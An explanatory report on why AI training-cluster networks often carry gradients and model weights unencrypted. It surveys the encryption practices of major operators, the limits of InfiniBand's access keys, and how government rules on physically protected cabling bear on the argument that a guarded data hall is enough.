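# Why AI cluster operators leave training fabrics unencrypted

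## What a training fabric carries and what encrypting it would mean

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are halls of servers holding thousands of accelerators. Accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. A single accelerator has too little memory and is too slow to train a large model alone. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives a deliberately rough estimate that training a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text would take a single GPU more than three years. So the accelerators divide the work and exchange their results at every step of training.

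AI training clusters move data over a dedicated high-speed network, called the training fabric or back-end fabric, and in many clusters this traffic is unencrypted. It includes gradients, the corrections that training computes, and often the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who can copy the signal from a cable or a switch can read them. Operators and vendors usually give some mix of five reasons: the data hall is guarded, encryption reduces throughput and adds latency, some switches have to compute on the data, encrypted traffic is harder to debug, and some of the hardware cannot encrypt at all. Judging these reasons requires knowing what the fabric carries and what encrypting it could mean.

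### The networks of a cluster

A GPU server typically has ports on several networks at once. Cisco (2025), in a guide to AI data centers, lists four:

- The front-end network connects the servers to users, to logging systems and to the rest of the data center.
- The storage network brings in the training data and takes out checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters.
- The management network gives administrators a separate way into servers, switches and storage devices.
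- The back-end network, the training fabric, connects accelerators in different servers to one another.

A cluster also has scale-up links, which are very short, very fast connections between accelerators in one server or rack. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of its 2025 reference design for GB200 systems, describes how NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in a rack and gives each of them 1.8 terabytes per second. The training fabric is roughly an order of magnitude slower. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for the network card in the newer Rubin design.

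The fabric also spans longer distances than scale-up links. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives lengths of up to 10 meters for scale-up links and 10 to 150 meters for back-end links. Fabric cables therefore leave the rack, cross the hall and connect to switches that serve many servers. According to the same paper, front-end and back-end networks can share one set of equipment, so they are not necessarily physically separate.

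### One training step

At the start of each step, every server loads its share of the text over the storage network. In the forward pass, the model processes that text layer by layer and produces predictions. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how the parameter should change to reduce the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters, and the next step starts.

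The data that crosses the fabric depends on how the operator has split the work. The simplest scheme is data parallelism, in which every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The copies have to stay identical, so before each update the accelerators combine their gradients in an all-reduce. This is a collective operation, a joint exchange among many accelerators, that leaves every participant with the sum. Since there is one gradient per parameter, the payload is about as large as the model. For a model of 128 million parameters at two bytes each, Avesani and colleagues put it at 256 megabytes per update.

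An all-reduce usually consists of two simpler operations, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with four participants. Servers A, B, C and D each start with a full set of gradients cut into four slices. After the reduce-scatter, A has the sum of everyone's first slice, B has the sum of the second, and so on. In the all-gather, the servers pass these sums around until each has all four. With N servers in a ring, each operation moves (N − 1)/N of the full data per server, so an all-reduce across four servers moves 2 × 3/4, or 1.5, times the size of the model per server.

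In this scheme the fabric carries gradients but not weights. Someone who recorded all the traffic would have the changes to the model, but would need the starting weights and the optimizer's settings to reconstruct the final weights.

The largest models cannot use this scheme because no accelerator has room for a complete copy. A common solution is sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator keeps only a fraction of the weights, called its shard, and fetches the rest from the others when it needs them. Two widely used versions are ZeRO-3 and FSDP ("fully sharded data parallel"), which is part of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

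Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes, and each of the four servers stores a quarter of every layer, 50 gigabytes in total. No server can compute even the first layer alone, so the four run an all-gather on that layer's *weights*, in which each sends its quarter to the others and receives the other three. Each server then runs the layer on its own text, discards the quarters it received and moves to the second layer. By the end of the forward pass, every server has received 150 gigabytes of weights. The backward pass needs the same weights, so the servers gather them again, for another 150 gigabytes. As each layer's gradients are computed, a reduce-scatter gives every server the summed gradients for the quarter it stores. That adds 150 gigabytes if gradients are sent at two bytes each, or 300 at four. The optimizer then updates each quarter on the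 server that stores it.

So between half and two thirds of the bytes in this example are weights. In the ring, server B receives the quarters belonging to A, C and D, and the data it sends includes its own quarter. A recording of B's traffic in both directions during one forward pass would therefore contain the entire model as it stood at that step, leaving aside how fast a real tap could collect it. Real servers spread this traffic over several ports, often eight, so tapping a single cable would capture only part of the model.

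The example closely follows ordinary practice. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FCDP*, count the same three collectives per layer under ZeRO-3, two all-gathers of weights and one reduce-scatter of gradients. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) describes the same pattern in the current version of PyTorch's FSDP, where some configurations add up the gradients at four bytes each. Engineers work hard to cut this traffic because it is slow, but the usual methods only make the weights cross the network less often. Park and colleagues halve the all-gather traffic between servers by keeping the gathered weights in the server's main memory between the two passes. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes keeping the expert weights of 22 of the model's 51 mixture-of-experts layers gathered between passes, which reduces their all-gathers to one per update. (Such layers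 contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token.) One per update is hard to avoid when every update changes the weights and every server needs the new values. The same is true of milder forms of sharding such as ZeRO-2, which leaves a full copy of the weights on every GPU but still has to distribute the updated weights after each step.

The one exception is when an operator confines each set of shards to a single server or rack and puts a complete copy of the model in every rack. The weights then travel over scale-up links, and the fabric carries only gradients between the copies. This is easier with racks of 72 GPUs than it was with servers of eight. Whether a given fabric carries weights therefore depends on the training configuration, which outsiders can rarely check.

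Other ways of splitting a model send activations, the intermediate results that the layers compute from the training text, over the network. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a run of consecutive layers, and each accelerator passes its activations to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves. It requires four all-reduces per layer in every step, by Avesani and colleagues' count, so operators prefer to keep it on scale-up links. Large training runs combine several of these schemes, and their fabrics carry a mixture of weights, gradients and activations.

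### RDMA, InfiniBand and RoCE

These bytes move by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. According to *RDMACell* (Yang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), an application places a request in a queue, bypassing the operating system, and the card fetches the data from memory by itself and sends it. Most training traffic consists of one-sided writes, which don't involve the receiving machine's processor. The software that protects a web connection, for example, normally runs on the processor. In RDMA the processor never handles the data, so encryption at full speed has to take place in the network hardware or on the accelerator.

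InfiniBand is a network technology with built-in RDMA and its own cards, switches and transport protocol. A central program, the subnet manager, configures the whole network. The transport is more than 25 years old and, according to Hoefler and colleagues, comes from a time when designers had plenty of bandwidth but little computation to spend on each bit. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for the Rubin systems, from April 2026, still specifies InfiniBand for the training fabric, with Ethernet for storage and management. InfiniBand's keys and partitions restrict which machines may communicate, but they do not encrypt anything.

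RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries RDMA over Ethernet, which ordinary data-center networks use. The current version, RoCEv2, keeps InfiniBand's transport largely unchanged and wraps each packet in UDP, IP and Ethernet headers. Switches use those outer headers to forward the packet like any other. Operators choose RoCE mostly to save money, since they don't need dedicated InfiniBand switches. Because a RoCEv2 packet is also an IP packet, protocols that encrypt IP traffic can in principle wrap it, which is not true of native InfiniBand. A group of vendors and cloud companies has since designed a successor to RoCE, Ultra Ethernet, with a new transport and its own encryption layer. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) date the first version to June 2025 and the latest to July 2026.

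### What cryptography can provide on a wire

People discussing training fabrics often use "encryption" to refer to three different protections. Confidentiality means someone who copies the traffic cannot read it. Integrity means the receiver can detect any change made in transit. Sender authentication means the receiver can tell whether a packet came from a machine that holds the right key.

Confidentiality addresses the theft of weights, and the other two protections address sabotage. An attacker who can alter packets can corrupt gradients, and under RDMA a forged packet may write directly into another machine's memory. Networks already attach checksums to packets, which catch bits flipped by a dusty connector or a bad cable. Checksums do not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters a packet can compute a new checksum to match. A cryptographic tag also detects changes,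 but an attacker cannot produce a valid one without the secret key.

The usual algorithm, AES-GCM, encrypts data and produces an authentication tag in one pass, but an operator can use it to produce only the tag. Test vectors for the Ethernet security standard MACsec, hosted by the standards body IEEE, include a 54-byte packet with a 128-bit tag and unencrypted contents. A fabric protected this way would resist tampering, but an eavesdropper could still read the weights it carries.

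How much a tag proves about the sender depends on who has the key. In Ultra Ethernet, all members of a "secure domain" derive their keys from one shared secret, so a valid tag shows only that some member sent the packet, and a compromised member could pose as another. A tag also doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again later. Protocols need counters to prevent this.

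### Link encryption and end-to-end encryption

The remaining choice is where encryption begins and ends. In a fabric with two layers of switches, a packet traveling from server A to server D in another part of the hall passes through three switches and four cables.

With link encryption, the port at one end of each cable encrypts the packet and the port at the other end decrypts it, so the packet is encrypted and decrypted four times. A tap on any of the cables yields only ciphertext. Inside each switch, however, the packet is plaintext, and anyone who controls a switch can read everything that passes through it. NVIDIA's GB200 design for 9,216 GPUs has 1,040 switches in its training fabric where this could happen.

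With end-to-end encryption, A's network card encrypts the packet and D's card decrypts it. Taps and switches get ciphertext, plus any headers the switches need for forwarding. They also reveal the timing and volume of the traffic, which neither method hides. Switches can no longer process the contents, which is a problem for some fabrics that rely on them to add up gradients in transit. Despite the name, the protection normally stops at the network card, and the data continues in plaintext to the accelerator's memory unless another mechanism protects it. Whoever controls server A or D can still read what that server sends and receives.

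Four protocols come up again and again:

- MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames from port to port, and is the standard form of link encryption.
- IPsec encrypts IP packets between two endpoints, whatever switches lie between them.
- PSP is Google's *psp-open-source project*, a streamlined relative of IPsec for very large data centers.
- The Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) is Ultra Ethernet's own end-to-end encryption, which the specification makes optional.

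PSP and TSS exist largely because of scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* notes that IPsec becomes awkward when a machine needs a great many secure tunnels, and a server in a large training job may exchange data with many others. PSP lets a card derive its receiving keys from one device key, so it doesn't have to store a key for every connection, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*. TSS lets a whole group of endpoints derive keys from one common key. It also lets the operator leave some transport headers readable, which Hoefler and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between leaking information and being able to monitor the network. All four protocols run over Ethernet or IP, so a native InfiniBand fabric or a rack full of NVLink would need its own encryption.

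## Which operators encrypt, and what the others rely on instead

Amazon encrypts the traffic between its training servers and states this in its public documentation. It is less clear whether Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle do, because companies rarely state in writing that a network is unencrypted, though they tend to advertise encryption when they use it. The evidence for these four is a mix of general promises of encryption with exceptions and detailed designs that don't list encryption as a feature. This is weaker evidence than a plain statement, since an operator can add encryption in a part of the network that a document doesn't cover.

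### Amazon Web Services

AWS rents accelerators in servers of fixed types, called instances. Training traffic between instances goes through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network interface that lets applications bypass the operating system, much as an RDMA card does. EFA runs on Nitro, Amazon's own hardware, which handles networking in place of the server's processor.

According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, Nitro hardware automatically encrypts traffic between instances of certain types, using 256-bit encryption that also authenticates the data. These types include the machines that customers use for training: P4d and P5 with older NVIDIA GPUs, P6-B200, P6-B300 and P6e-GB200 with newer ones, and Trn1 and Trn2 with Amazon's own Trainium chips. EFA traffic skips the usual software path, but the hardware still encrypts it between members of a cluster, according to AWS's *Data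 protection*, a page of guidance for high-performance computing.

The instances must be in the same region and in the same virtual network or two directly connected ones, and their traffic must not pass through a virtual device such as a load balancer. An ordinary training job already meets these conditions. The encryption does not cover scale-up links, because traffic between two GPUs over NVLink never reaches the network card. It also does not cover every AWS instance type. To demonstrate a setting that lets customers monitor or enforce encryption inside their networks, AWS uses a small instance type whose traffic the hardware does not encrypt.

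According to both documentation pages, the encryption has no impact on network performance, though neither page gives measurements. Even so, Amazon's practice shows that a large operator can sell an encrypted training fabric as a standard product. Unlike many operators, Amazon designs the network hardware at both ends of the connection, which gives it an advantage here.

### Google Cloud

Google commits to encrypting customer data inside its own networks, apart from the exceptions noted in Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025. For traffic between virtual machines, each pair of host servers agrees on a session key and replaces it periodically. Google first did this kind of encryption in software. Google Cloud explained when it released the PSP protocol that the software version used too much processing power, so Google used PSP to move the work to network cards.

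This commitment doesn't cover all the traffic in a training cluster. In the document, Google treats NVLink, which connects GPUs, and ICI, which connects its own accelerators (TPUs), as separate from the networks being described. The NVLink exception resembles the gap at Amazon. The ICI exception is larger, because ICI can join thousands of TPUs and carries much of the traffic that would cross the training fabric in a GPU cluster. Google doesn't say in the document whether it encrypts ICI traffic.

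Google's recent GPU machines have a separate training fabric. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* lists the A3 Ultra, A4, A4X and A4X Max types, all of which use RoCE. It describes in detail how these RDMA networks differ from ordinary virtual networks. For example, customers cannot connect an RDMA network to other networks or copy its traffic for inspection, and the version for bare-metal servers (physical machines rented without a virtualization layer) has no configurable firewall. The page does not mention encryption.

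Google's documentation doesn't settle whether the general commitment covers the GPU fabric. The commitment applies to connections between virtual machines in Google's virtual private networks. It could therefore apply to a RoCE network for virtual machines, which is formally one of those networks, but Google never mentions RDMA in it. Even read literally, the commitment excludes the A4X Max, which is a bare-metal machine.

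Google built Falcon, a transport that can carry RDMA, into network hardware. Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues (2025) write in *Falcon* that the transport "can operate with inline encryption", using PSP or IPsec, but this does not show that Google has turned encryption on. The abstract of a talk at the Linux networking conference Netdev makes the stronger claim that Falcon encrypts and authenticates all the data of the protocols it carries, connection by connection. Neither source helps much with training fabrics, because Google Cloud offers Falcon networks only for its H4D machines, which have no GPUs.

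### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have described their largest training networks in unusual detail. These networks run Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), an extension of RoCE that spreads each connection's packets over many paths and routes around broken links. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs on as many as 75,000 GPUs and reports that OpenAI has used MRC to train models for ChatGPT and Codex. The weights that cross these fabrics are therefore among the most valuable anywhere. *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), an IETF draft on routing in training networks, lists Oracle as another operator of MRC clusters.

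*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) lists the protocol's mandatory and optional features, which deal with choosing paths, limiting the data in flight, recovering lost packets, controlling congestion and surviving failures. None of them encrypts data or adds a cryptographic tag, and the paper's table of packet headers has no field for such a tag. MRC's designers borrowed ideas from Ultra Ethernet, including its congestion control, but the listed features include no counterpart to TSS, Ultra Ethernet's optional encryption layer.

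MRC doesn't include encryption, so OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to add it separately. As with RoCE, an operator could run MACsec on every cable or wrap the packets in another protocol without changing MRC, so the traffic may still be encrypted.

### InfiniBand's keys

Operators who leave a fabric unencrypted still need to control which machines can communicate. InfiniBand has the most elaborate system for this, though its heavy use of the word "key" can mislead. According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, these keys "are not involved in cryptographic operations" and serve as access tokens. The sender puts a number in the packet, and the receiving hardware drops the packet if the number doesn't match a stored value.

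| Key | What a matching key allows | Where the hardware checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Changing the settings of a card or switch | On the device whose settings would change |
| Partition key (P_Key) | Sending packets to other members of a partition | On the cards and the switches next to them |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Sending messages to a queue that accepts many senders | On the receiving card |
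| Memory keys (L_Key, R_Key) | Reading or writing a registered region of memory, locally or from another machine | On the card of the machine that owns the memory |

The subnet manager assigns the partitions. Suppose a cloud company rents servers A and B to one customer and server C to another. The subnet manager places A and B in partition 0x0012 and C in partition 0x0034. The top bit of a 16-bit partition key marks a full member, and the other 15 identify the partition. (Limited members can exchange packets only with full members.) All three servers are full members, so A and B have the key 0x8012 and C has 0x8034.

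During an all-gather, A sends B a packet that contains part of a layer's weights. The header holds B's address, the partition key 0x8012, and the connection and sequence numbers. Because this is an RDMA write, the packet also carries the destination address in B's memory and the memory key for that region. The weights come next, followed by two checksums. The switch next to A confirms that A's port may use 0x8012. The switch next to B checks the partition key again, as does B's card, which then writes the weights to memory.

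If C's tenant sends B a packet with C's own key, B rejects it because B's table has no entry for partition 0x0034. If the tenant puts 0x8012 in the header instead, the switch next to C drops the packet because the subnet manager never assigned that key to C's port. This protection comes from switches that tie each key to a physical port, a check the operator has to enable. Without it, a forged packet that got past C's own card would carry a partition key that B accepts. Keeping the keys secret would not prevent this, because fifteen bits allow only 32,768 values and C's tenant could try all of them very quickly.

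None of these checks stops someone from copying the signal on a cable between A and B. The copy would contain the unencrypted weights, the partition key and the rest of the header. Anyone who controls a switch on the route can get the same data. Someone who could insert packets between two switches would also avoid the check at the sender's port, since, according to NVIDIA's guide, enforcement happens at ports that connect to hosts. A packet with the key 0x8012 would then pass the remaining partition checks. It would still need the right connection details, but those are readable in the copied traffic.

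Partitions also do not protect servers in the same partition from each other. If an intruder takes over one server, the partition key does not protect the others.

Memory keys limit what a misbehaving server can reach in another server's memory. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, the hardware ties each remote memory key to particular connections and memory regions, and silently discards any packet whose key doesn't match. But the key is sent in a readable header. In MRC, which inherits memory keys from RoCE, every data packet carries the memory address and the remote key so that the receiving card can store packets immediately in whatever order they arrive (Araujo et al.). A single packet captured on an unencrypted cable would reveal both.

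The queue key matters less for training because it applies to datagrams and not to the RDMA writes that make up most of the traffic.

The management key protects the most powerful functions, because anyone who can reconfigure the network can also redraw its partitions. How well the key protects them depends on its settings. At the lowest protection level in NVIDIA's guide, a device includes its management key in its reply to a routine query without checking who sent the query. Higher levels hide the key or reject queries that lack it. A recovery feature removes the protection if a device reports a wrong key and the subnet manager doesn't respond within a set period. This lets an operator regain control after the subnet manager fails, but the operator can disable the feature by making the period infinite.

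NVIDIA presents the lack of encryption as deliberate. Its article on multilayered security contrasts the keys with cryptographic protocols that secure every byte, "which can impact speed".

### Oracle's design for tenants with root access

Oracle rents out bare-metal servers on which the customer has root access, meaning full control of the operating system, but InfiniBand's designers assumed that a single trusted organization would run the whole network. Oracle's account of how it adapted InfiniBand when introducing it for its GB200 clusters shows what InfiniBand's keys require in practice to keep hostile customers apart.

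Oracle's older clusters use RoCE and a simpler method. A server must authenticate itself with 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to an Ethernet network, before it can access the training fabric. The switch then configures the port for the cluster the customer has rented. This process verifies the server's identity when it joins but does not, by itself, encrypt or authenticate the packets that follow.

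InfiniBand has no such admission step, so Oracle starts with partitions. Each rented cluster gets its own partition, and every server in it is a full member. All devices also belong to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach them. Oracle makes the servers limited members of that partition so they can't use it to contact one another. The network cards and the neighboring switches enforce the partition rules. A customer with root access could try to replace a card's firmware, so Oracle configures the cards to accept only signed firmware.

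Partition membership depends on identifying each card, which the subnet manager does by a 64-bit number called a GUID. Oracle found that a customer with root access can change a card's GUID, and NVIDIA's own guide warns that an untrusted card may report a false one. NVIDIA's article on multilayered security, however, describes GUIDs as hard-coded and spoofing as "nearly impossible".

If a customer copies another customer's GUID, the subnet manager detects the duplicate and may shut off both customers' cards. To prevent this, Oracle records the GUID of every card and switch during factory testing and generates a file that lists each link in the network. The subnet manager compares the network it discovers with this file, and when a GUID appears on the wrong port, it disables only that port. This is a strong defense against impostor devices, but it would not detect a passive tap on a fiber,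 because a tap has no GUID.

A customer might also try to impersonate the subnet manager. According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use one management key for the entire network. Oracle assigns a different key to every switch and card and replaces the keys daily, so a stolen key gives access to only one device, for at most a day or so. It also enables a firewall in the cards' firmware that stops customers' servers from sending subnet-management packets, and locks the setting before handing over the server. Rate limits keep customers from overwhelming the subnet manager with the requests they are still allowed to send.

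Oracle does not mention encrypting the traffic in this account, and InfiniBand's keys do not encrypt it. Customers' gradients and weights therefore probably cross these fabrics as plaintext, unless the customers encrypt the data on their own GPUs. This is the strongest evidence that any of these operators runs an unencrypted fabric, but it is still an inference. Oracle designed carefully against a customer with complete control of a server, but the design does not address an attacker with access to the cables or switches.

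### NVIDIA's security profiles

Oracle had to join the InfiniBand trade association to get the specifications, and worked with its hardware vendor to understand undocumented details. Few operators will do as much. NVIDIA acknowledges that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. The substitutes for encryption may therefore be only partly in place on many fabrics.

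In 2026 NVIDIA responded by adding three security profiles to its network-management software, the Unified Fabric Manager. The operator picks a profile and the software applies the settings, which NVIDIA says takes minutes instead of the hours or days needed for manual configuration. The General profile is a basic configuration for single-tenant clusters. Bare Metal Cloud separates tenants with partition keys. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds randomized management keys, a list of permitted GUIDs, stricter treatment of requests to the subnet manager, and rate limits. A companion tool checks and scores the configuration and suggests fixes.

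These measures resemble much of what Oracle built by hand, and none of them encrypts the data. NVIDIA's announcement describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated", but the phrase refers to the partition key, which has no cryptographic role according to NVIDIA's own guide.

The profiles also provide the least protection for the clusters where a theft of weights might matter most. A company that trains its own model on a cluster it doesn't share has no other tenants to keep out, so the General profile is meant for it. Partitions would add little there, because all the servers work on the same job and have to exchange data. Protecting the weights on the cables and in the switches then depends mainly on controlling who can enter the building and log in to the equipment.

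## The argument that a guarded data hall is enough

Operators who leave a fabric unencrypted usually rely on the walls around it. RDP's *Network and Access Security for GPU Clusters* (2026), a design guide from an Indian server manufacturer, takes this position openly. RDMA traffic is generally unencrypted, so the guide tells operators to treat the fabric as a "physically bounded trust domain" that never extends beyond infrastructure they control. Written out in steps, the argument is:

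1. The plaintext never leaves a space that the operator controls.
2. Only vetted people can enter that space.
3. Someone has to be in that space to read the traffic.
4. Encrypting the traffic therefore adds little protection.

This argument is stronger than it may sound to anyone used to the advice to encrypt everything. The US government accepts a version of it for its own secrets.

### How classified data travels unencrypted

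US defense inspectors use a checklist that allows two ways of sending classified information electronically, according to the June 2026 version reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026). One is a communications system authorized by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The other is a protected distribution system, a guarded, hardened or alarmed cable route that may carry the data unencrypted.

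*Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), usually called CNSSI 7003, sets the rules for these cable routes. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security standards for government systems that hold national security information. The rules depend on the area a cable passes through. The most important type is the controlled access area, a building or part of one under direct physical control, where anyone without authorization is escorted or under continuous surveillance.

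Suppose an agency has two rooms, both controlled to the Secret level, and a cable between them that carries Secret data. Inside the rooms the cable needs no special carrier, because the area's level matches the data's. If the cable crosses a hallway controlled only to the Confidential level, the agency has to run it through metal or heavy plastic pipe, or use armored cable. If it crosses an area with weaker control, where CNSS considers tapping unlikely or where someone has legal authority to remove a tap, the agency needs something stronger, such as a steel conduit with welded or glued joints that an inspector checks at a random time at least once a day. If the cable crosses an area that nobody controls, the agency has to encrypt the data.

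If Secret data can cross a room as plaintext because everyone there has clearance for it, then weights should be able to cross a training fabric inside one hall as plaintext when everyone in the hall is trusted with them. Private companies already work under these rules. The *Industry Protected Distribution System (PDS) transition guidance* (2016) gave defense contractors with security clearances until September 30, 2018, to make their cable routes compliant.

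This is about as strong as the physical argument gets, but the precedent has conditions. CNSS tells agencies to consider encryption before they build a protected route, and prefers encryption for connecting separate sites. It recommends against protected routes in places where the threat is high. It also designs them to detect tampering more than to prevent it, which is why inspections take up so much of the document. For Top Secret data, someone has to check the route two to four times a day, depending on the local threat, and conduct a closer technical inspection one to four times a year. (Alarmed routes and routes under constant observation are exempt from the daily checks, and routes inside areas controlled to the Secret level or higher usually are too.)

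Permission to use plaintext inside the room depends on the room's controls, which include government background investigations of the people who work there. Companies usually vet their staff much less thoroughly. The precedent therefore doesn't support an operator that hasn't matched these controls.

### Civilian rules have been dropping the exception

Outside classified work, US rules used to treat physical protection as a full substitute for encryption. Recent versions mostly don't.

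The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, the main catalog of security controls for federal systems. Control SC-8 requires an organization to protect the confidentiality or integrity of data it transmits, or both, "by physical or logical means". In revision 4, an enhancement to this control, SC-8(1), required encryption or another cryptographic mechanism unless the organization had chosen alternative physical safeguards, according to the text in Tenable's *Cryptographic or Alternate Physical Protection*. NIST removed that exception in revision 5, and protected distribution systems are now a separate enhancement, SC-8(5), which organizations can choose on its own.

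NIST also changed its explanation of the risk. The revision 4 text, as given in Tenable's *Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity*, described paths "outside the physical protection of a controlled boundary" as exposed to interception. Revision 5 refers simply to unprotected paths. Its design principle on trusted communications channels calls for both restricting access to a channel and protecting the data from end to end.

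The change is clearer in SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government data. Requirement 3.13.8 in revision 2 called for encryption in transit "unless otherwise protected by alternative physical safeguards", as Ancitus' *3.13.8 — Encrypt in Transit* quotes it. NIST's discussion gave a protected distribution system as an example of one, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*. Revision 3, from May 2024, dropped the exception and requires cryptography for this data in transit and in storage, on internal and external networks. Schellman, an audit firm, notes that revision 3 also added a requirement on physical access to transmission lines, so companies must now guard the cables in addition to encrypting the data. The older text still matters because the Defense Department told its contractors in 2024 to keep following revision 2.

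FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, is the closest of these to a training cluster because its guidance explicitly covered traffic between servers. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *SC-8 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity*, a provider had to protect every data flow with cryptography, physical safeguards or both, including flows "between compute instances". A provider that chose physical safeguards had to keep the data inside a controlled access area or a hardened or alarmed cable route, and adopt seven further controls on physical access and monitoring, such as round-the-clock guards and video surveillance. The myctrl.tools page also shows that the Defense Department used the same guidance for its own cloud requirements up to Impact Level 6, which covers Secret data.

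A guarded hall could therefore qualify, though FedRAMP's guidance, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *SC-8.1*, "strongly encouraged" providers to choose encryption. Reviewers sometimes went further. The consultancy InfusionPoints reported in *FedRAMP in Five* (2020) that reviewers had begun to demand encryption even inside a system's boundary, for every protocol that supports it. A native InfiniBand fabric might still have passed by that standard, because its protocol has no encryption to turn on.

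FedRAMP's current rules no longer explicitly offer physical protection as an alternative to encryption. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* includes cryptographic protection in the baselines for service classes B, C and D, but doesn't include protected distribution systems in any of them. Neither that document nor FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* contains the older explanation of when a provider may substitute one for the other. Knox Systems, which sells compliance services, says the new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP has left more room for alternatives to encryption in its newer, automated approval process. *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) asked providers to "encrypt or otherwise secure network traffic".

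None of this binds a company that trains its own model in its own building, but it is evidence of what government security specialists consider adequate. For unclassified data, they have moved toward requiring encryption. They may have done so partly because encryption came to add little overhead on ordinary networks. If so, the change is weaker evidence about fabrics, where the overhead is still disputed. But an operator can no longer say that the US government generally treats a locked room as equivalent to encryption.

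### Where the controlled space ends

The claim that plaintext never leaves a controlled space is easiest to defend when a building has a single tenant. The company owns or leases the whole building, employs the guards, and keeps the fabric inside one hall or a few adjoining ones, so no cable passes through anyone else's space. To tap a fiber, an outsider would have to get past the fence, the lobby and the door of the hall, and then find the right cable among thousands.

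When the fabric runs between buildings on a campus, whether a guarded data hall is enough depends on the cable's route. CNSS rules normally require an unencrypted cable between buildings to lie at least one meter underground, on land that the government or the responsible contractor owns or leases. In a medium-threat location, it also needs about 20 centimeters of concrete around it. The manholes need special locks or alarms. For short runs, the cable may instead hang between buildings, at least five meters up and lit at night. An ordinary telecom duct with a standard manhole cover would not meet these rules, but an AI company could build ducts that do, and on a private, fenced campus the extra cost would probably be small compared with the cost of the accelerators.

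The controlled space ends where a cluster extends to another site. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models together. No company can guard hundreds of miles of fiber. Microsoft's documentation says the company uses MACsec to encrypt customer traffic between its data centers once the traffic leaves physical boundaries that Microsoft controls. RDP also acknowledges that a lack of encryption becomes a real security problem when a fabric spans facilities without other safeguards.

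In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying traffic from the private links between Google's data centers, and between Yahoo's, in a program called MUSCULAR. Google encrypted the connections between users and its servers, but its front-end servers removed that encryption before passing the data into the internal network, so the data traveled between data centers as plaintext. A hand-drawn sketch in the leaked slides marked where the encryption was removed.

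According to the *Post*, a telecommunications company outside the United States gave the agencies secret access to a cable or switch that carried the traffic. GCHQ stored three to five days of data in a buffer, and NSA software decoded the companies' internal data formats and picked out what the agency wanted. In one 30-day period around the end of 2012, the program sent more than 181 million records to NSA headquarters.

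Google had already approved a plan to encrypt the links between its data centers, and it sped up the work in summer 2013, after the first Snowden disclosures. Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans within weeks of the *Post*'s report. In March 2014, Google announced that it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between its data centers.

This case is a weaker precedent for training fabrics than people often claim. The agencies collected the data outside Google's buildings, with help from a company that carried its traffic. The published documents did not show anyone tapping a cable inside a Google data hall. Google's initial response also distinguished between data inside and outside its facilities. In a 2017 paper on its cloud, it committed to encrypting data that left physical boundaries under its control, and described data inside them as generally authenticated but not necessarily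 encrypted. It later extended the commitment to its internal networks, but it is still unclear whether that covers the GPU fabric.

The case is still relevant because it shows that intelligence agencies will take bulk traffic from private networks and decode unfamiliar internal formats, so a training framework's obscure traffic format offers little protection. It also shows how an operator can misjudge where its controlled space ends. Google's links were private in that they carried no other customer's data, but the company didn't control the places they passed through.

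### Who is in the hall

In a shared colocation building, several companies rent space from a landlord, often in locked cages in the same hall. A cage can count as controlled space if the tenant decides who enters it. But if a cluster outgrows one cage and its cables run through shared trays or corridors, the tenant no longer controls all the space they pass through. In a close parallel, CNSS says that an agency controlling the first and fourth floors of a building must encrypt data in a cable that passes through the two uncontrolled floors between them, even inside a steel conduit.

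The landlord's staff may also guard the doors, maintain the cooling and hold the master keys. CNSS requires an assessment of tapping risk to consider, among other factors, unaffiliated tenants in the same facility, uncleared people in or near it, contract security, and nearby infrastructure that needs maintenance. A cloud customer is in a weaker position than a colocation tenant because it controls no part of the hall and has to trust the provider's vetting. For customers who need protection from the operator itself, RDP suggests confidential computing, which runs code in hardware-isolated memory.

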